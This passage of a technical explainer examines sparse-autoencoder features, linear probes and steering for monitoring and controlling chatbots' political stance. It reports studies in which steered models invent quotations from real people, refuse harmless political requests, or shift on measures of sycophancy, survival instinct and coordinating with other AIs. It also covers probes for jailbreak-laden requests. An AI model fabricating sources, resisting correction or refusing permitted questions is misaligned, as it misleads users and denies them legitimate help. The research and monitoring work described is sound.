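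The first feature can still score well in a careless test. If the company compares the 500 one-sided answers with 9,500 answers about cooking and travel, and the feature fires on ten of the latter, its precision is 98 per cent and its AUC is 0.95. When the comparison is with neutral answers about immigration instead, its AUC is 0.65.

Even a test with the right kind of neutral text can flatter the feature if it has too little of it. With 500 one-sided and 500 neutral answers about immigration, the first feature's precision is 60 per cent. A crossed test set has a similar balance, so the company has to convert the results to the proportions it expects in use:

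$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of answers that take a side, $r$ is the share of those on which the feature fires, and $f$ is the share of neutral answers on which it fires. With $\pi = 0.05$ and $r = 0.9$, a precision of 90 per cent requires $f$ to be about 0.5 per cent. If the feature fires on none of $n$ neutral answers, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that $f$ is below about $3/n$. To show that $f$ is below 0.5 per cent, it therefore needs 600 neutral answers on which the feature never fires.

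The same correction works for the F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a calibrated F1 to match SAE features to the tags that people put on their posts in online forums. In the notation above, it is

$$F1 = \frac{2r}{2r + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} f + (1-r)}$$

where the researcher chooses $\pi$ instead of taking it from the test set. At $\pi = 0.05$, the two immigration features score 0.14 and 0.63. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better labels by setting $\pi$ to 0.001, which multiplies the false-alarm rate by 999.

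### Stances that the feature misses

One answer might be, "Twelve thousand visas a year is as many as the housing supply can absorb, so senators should not raise the limit." It takes a side without mentioning borders, crime or jobs. Suppose 200 of the 500 one-sided answers are worded this plainly, and the second feature fires on 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. It would then fire on 290 of the 500, or 58 per cent.

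To discover this, the company has to read a random sample of unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones, because the missed answers are all unflagged. In this example, about 2 per cent of unflagged answers take a side, so a sample of 200 should contain four or five that do.

The misses also distort any estimate of which way the chatbot leans. If its arguments for more immigration cite statistics and its arguments for less immigration repeat familiar slogans, a feature that depends on slogans will make the chatbot look more hostile to immigration than it is. A monitor that uses a feature for only one side will always show a lean towards that side, even if the chatbot argues for both sides equally often.

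### A validation checklist

Before relying on a feature, the company should test it on:

1. Neutral answers about the same issue, written by the chatbot itself. Text from elsewhere is a poor substitute, since Tam's party features fired on tweets but on none of the 84 prompts given to the Instruct model.
2. Answers on both sides, with a separate detection rate for each.
3. Plainly worded arguments, and answers that report an opinion without sharing it.
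4. Issues that played no part in choosing the feature or its threshold. If the monitor is only for immigration, new questions about immigration take their place.
5. A linear probe, trained on the same labelled answers and tested on the same new ones.

It is also worth asking a language model directly whether each answer takes a side, since this requires no access to activations.

### Features against linear probes

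A probe trained directly on the model's activations may well make the SAE feature unnecessary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. According to the summary by Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni's team trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and a second classifier on the SAE's features for the same token. They repeated this with little training data, with one class much rarer than the other, and with some wrong labels. The SAE classifier did not outperform the probe in any of these settings.

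*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. SAE features also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations, such as a stance probe that actually detects numbered lists, until simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the researchers' earlier ones. The researchers also suspect that reconstruction loss is a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness, so a company choosing between two SAEs for a political monitor should test both on stance.

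In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to checklist item 4. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training), and held back some jailbreaks for the final test. According to notes on the work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the team expected a probe on a few SAE features to pick up fewer accidental correlations than a probe on the full activations. Instead, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes did worse. The notes also say that features that look interpretable often fail to fire on texts that fit their label, which would matter for political monitors. After these and related results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

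Harmful intent may be easier to detect than stance. The closest political comparison is Tam's, in which the probe on the SAE code did only slightly worse than the probe on the full activations. But the SAE probe combined many features, so a monitor built on a single feature would probably do much worse.

When Tam prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the party of each tweet's author, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. Tam attributes part of the gap between the model and the probe to the many tweets with no partisan content, which lower accuracy but have little effect on AUC. However, the probe was tested on the same tweets. Its mean scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart, and if the scores were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would classify about 83 per cent of the tweets correctly. A larger model might do better when asked, and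 stance is easier to guess than party when a tweet states an opinion plainly.

Other evidence favours asking a language model. Wu and colleagues (2025) created AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and steering models towards them. Peng and colleagues report that four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, beat SAE features at detecting 500 concepts.

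Probes still need good labels. A probe trained on Republican and Democratic tweets can respond to topic instead of stance, just as a feature can. But the company can choose a probe's training texts and correct the probe by adding neutral answers, whereas the features of a finished SAE are fixed.

### Using features to find what nobody thought to test

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. They think SAEs are better for finding concepts that nobody has named. In one of their examples, SAE features showed that when people chose between two chatbot answers, they tended to reject answers emphasising environmental sustainability. A company that trained a chatbot on these preferences might give it a political slant that no existing monitor was designed to catch.

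An unreliable feature can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, whereas in a monitor each of its errors becomes a false alarm or a miss. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that answers about sustainability lose, people or a language model can mark every answer that mentions sustainability, and the researcher can then count the losses without using the activations. If the feature mixed the topic with a stance, marking the two separately will show it.

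The check can reject a false hypothesis drawn from the features, but it cannot supply one that the features miss. In a topic-only dictionary, for instance, no feature would show that the chatbot favours one side of an issue. Peng and colleagues also concede that people interested mainly in known concepts have less reason to work on SAEs. The immigration monitor detects a known concept, so the best use of an SAE there is probably to look for patterns in the answers that the probe misclassified.

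### Suppressing the bias and losing the subject

A company that finds a lean might try to remove it by steering. Take again the topic of abortion $t$, the stance against it $s$ and the mixed feature $m = (t+s)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating $m$ replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot m)\,m$$

| Text | Activation | After ablating $m$ | After ablating $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against abortion | $t+s$ | $0$ | $t$ |
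| Neutral | $t$ | $(t-s)/2$ | $t$ |
| For abortion | $t-s$ | $t-s$ | $t$ |

Ablating the pure stance direction leaves the topic in place in all three texts: anti-abortion, neutral and in favour of abortion. Ablating the mixed direction removes both stance and topic from the anti-abortion text but doesn't change the text in favour of abortion. The neutral text loses half its topic and gains a stance in favour of abortion, so ablating the mixed direction to make the model neutral would instead make it lean that way.

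A gentler method is to set the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts only what the feature contributes. This leaves the neutral text unchanged if the feature does not fire on it, but the model still loses the subject of the anti-abortion text. Zeroing the "for abortion" feature too would treat both sides equally, but the model would then lose the subject whenever a text takes either side.

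Steering with a feature that mixes topic and stance can bring its topic into unrelated answers and shift the model's stance on other issues. For example, Anthropic's pro-life feature shifted answers about immigration.

Steering towards neutrality has a different risk, which is that the chatbot can refuse more questions without any change in its bias score. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 questions and supports each side 50 times, while another supports each side five times and refuses the other 90. A score that compares only how often each side is supported is zero for both. But a student who asks the second chatbot for the best case against immigration will usually be refused. A company that steers its chatbot this way should therefore report refusals alongside bias, and check whether the chatbot can still argue either side on request.

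### Refusals after ablation in Gemma

In Kabir's experiments, an intervention on political features increased refusals. He first tested Gemma and Llama without changing their activations. Each model answered 126 two-choice political questions. The prompts assigned no persona, a liberal persona or a conservative one, and included no arguments, liberal arguments or conservative arguments. Gemma readily adopted both personas, but Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues.

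Kabir then steered both models towards conservative answers with two methods. Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples. Steering Target Atoms builds its vector from SAE features that activate with different strength and frequency on the two sets. With both methods, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers and seldom refused. Llama mostly refused more often, even when the vector was built from SAE features.

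However, Gemma's new stance was not very stable. When prompts contained arguments for or against a position, steered Gemma was less consistent than steered Llama on several topics, including immigration. A test that only counts conservative answers would not detect this inconsistency.

Kabir ablated 71 political features in Gemma, about 0.05 per cent of its dictionary, by setting them to zero. Refusals rose across topics, so Gemma behaved more like Llama. Kabir concludes that a model may refuse a harmless political request because it lacks the features to answer it, rather than because of its safety training.

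The result fits mixed features or topic features better than pure stance features. Kabir looked for features that respond more to liberal answers than to conservative ones. If these features represented only a liberal stance, setting them to zero should have made Gemma's answers more conservative. If they also represented the question's topic, setting them to zero would have left Gemma with less information for choosing either answer.

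General damage to the model could also explain the refusals. Kabir's refusal category includes cases where the model gave no answer, so garbled text would count as a refusal. He reports no comparison with removing 71 unrelated features, which would show how many refusals come from removing any active features. Asking the ablated model two-choice questions about cooking would also help test for general damage.

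Most of the 71 features may have contributed little to the result. Kabir calculated Arad and colleagues' output score for each one. The highest was 0.88, but three quarters of the features scored 0.000002 or less. A handful could cause most of the refusals, and setting features to zero one at a time would identify them. It is also unclear how Kabir arrived at 71. The rule he gives would admit at least the 368 features with a positive difference in frequency, so he must have applied a further filter.

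### Invented quotations

Steering can also make a model's claims less reliable. When Tam steered Llama along the partisan direction on 150 prompts about contested issues, the model often attributed opinions to real people and organisations from the matching political camp. At the lowest strength, the rightward completion of "Medicare for All would" quoted Republican congressman Mo Brooks on "a massive tax increase" and gave a figure of 20 to 30 per cent. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything these people had said.

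Across the 150 prompts, leftward steering produced invented statements attributed to Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky and Senator Debbie Stabenow, among others. Rightward steering produced invented statements attributed to the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit. Tam concludes that the direction encodes who speaks for each side as well as what each side believes.

That is plausible because the direction comes from tweets by politicians, who often name their allies and opponents. Anything that separates the two parties' tweets, including names, can become part of the direction. A direction from matched texts, in which both sides mention the same people, should contain less information about names. Steering with it might still produce invented quotations if the model has learned that opinionated news articles contain quotations.

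Tam does not report how often the unsteered model invents quotations, so the size of the effect is unknown. Llama also invented a source when Tam removed the partisan direction instead of adding to it. Its completion of "Packing the Supreme Court would be" included a newspaper byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. Prompts that are partial sentences may lead the model to imitate news articles. Counting invented sources in unsteered answers, and in answers steered along random directions, would separate the effect of the partisan direction from that of the prompt format.

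The practical danger for a company is that the Mo Brooks answer would pass a stance test, because it is fluent, stays on topic and takes the intended side. The test needs a separate check that every quotation and study in the answer exists.

Removing the partisan direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical sentence, and its answer on a 15-dollar minimum wage gave benefits and costs. But it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, and said repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis", a liberal one. Tam suggests that the model's general leftward lean lies outside the direction, that partisanship occupies more than one dimension, or that later layers restore it.

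The first explanation cannot account for the Medicare answer, which leans right. Tam also describes the Supreme Court answer as left-leaning, although it calls adding justices "a disaster for American democracy", which is closer to the Republican position. The second and third explanations fit the mixed results better.

Using zero as the neutral point may also contribute. Zero is close to the midpoint between the parties' average tweet scores, but the scores of Tam's 84 prompts leaned Republican. If the two sets of scores are comparable, setting the prompts' scores to zero pushes the model left on most prompts. One could instead replace the component along the partisan direction with its average on neutral texts about the same issue.

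### Choosing, combining and filtering features

Several methods try to make steering more precise despite an imperfect dictionary. The simplest is to select features by an output score, which measures their effect on the model's output. Two results, neither concerning stance, differ on how much this helps. It nearly doubled Arad and colleagues' steering scores at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but Jørgensen and Hansen found only a modest benefit from the same score, possibly because they had already selected features that matched human labels well, leaving less to improve.

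Combining features can cancel a topic they share, for example by subtracting "for abortion" from "against abortion", but only if both features contain the topic in equal amounts. Steering Target Atoms shows that a combination can still make a model refuse more often.

The third method starts from a contrast between two sets of texts and uses the SAE to filter it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, compute each feature's average activation on positive and negative examples. They keep the $k$ features with the largest differences, set the others to zero, rebuild the activations, and add back the reconstruction error. If $I_k$ is the set of features they keep, the difference between the two averages becomes

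$$v = \sum_{j \in I_k} \left(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\right) d_j + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative examples. A topic feature that fires equally on both sets contributes nothing to $v$, and two mixed features for opposite sides contribute their difference, in which the topic cancels. The last term brings back any stance information that the features missed, along with whatever noise the error contains.

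How well the filter works depends on which positive and negative examples it compares. If the positive examples are Republican tweets and the negative ones are Democratic tweets, Tam's feature for numbered lists would differ between the two sets and could pass the filter.

Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts each. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of answers showing each behaviour. The filtered columns are averages over the four values of $k$ they tried, from 1,000 to 10,000.

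| Behaviour | Probe | Filtered probe | Difference in means | Filtered difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 24 | 8 | 38 | 40.5 |
| Refusal | 32 | 32 | 34 | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 18 | 16 | 22.5 |
| Survival instinct | 10 | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 8 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 9.5 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Average | 17.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 21.8 |

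Zhao and colleagues report that filtering generally helps, but they compare the best of four values of $k$ with a single unfiltered result. Averaged over $k$, filtering raised the score for difference in means by about 2 points and lowered the probe's score by about 3. One answer out of 50 changes a score by 2 points, so neither change is strong evidence. Filtering makes sense for political stance, but the unfiltered contrast should be the baseline.

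### Does SAE steering beat simple baselines?

In AxBench's original steering test, SAE features did worse than both prompting and fine-tuning. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels and a poor choice of steering strength made SAEs look worse than they are. They took posts and their user-assigned tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including one on politics. For each pair of feature and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens that activate the feature predicted the tag. They kept the 50 best pairs per forum and chose a separate strength for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

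On several forums, steering with the selected features in Gemma 2 9B worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting did better than steering overall, but the two were much closer on including the concept, so most of the difference must come from fluency or from following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful for products than for research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

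The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it seems. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen tested features on their own tags. Prompting also scored higher on those tags than on the usual feature labels, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher if they had tested it on the same tags.

More importantly for politics, AxBench gives a model credit for mentioning a concept, regardless of what it says about the concept. Answers for more immigration visas and for fewer can both receive full marks. A topic feature could therefore score very well on AxBench without changing the model's stance. A fairer test would use the bill questions to compare feature steering, an unfiltered contrast vector and a prompt, all aimed at the same policy.

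A prompt can name the topic and the stance separately, for example by asking for the strongest arguments on both sides of a visa limit. It can also limit the request to immigration, which a vector added to every token cannot do. But prompts can have side effects too. Telling Claude to oppose abortion also changed its answers about immigration. A prompt also works only if the model follows it, and Llama refused many of Kabir's requests for conservative answers whether he used prompts or steering.
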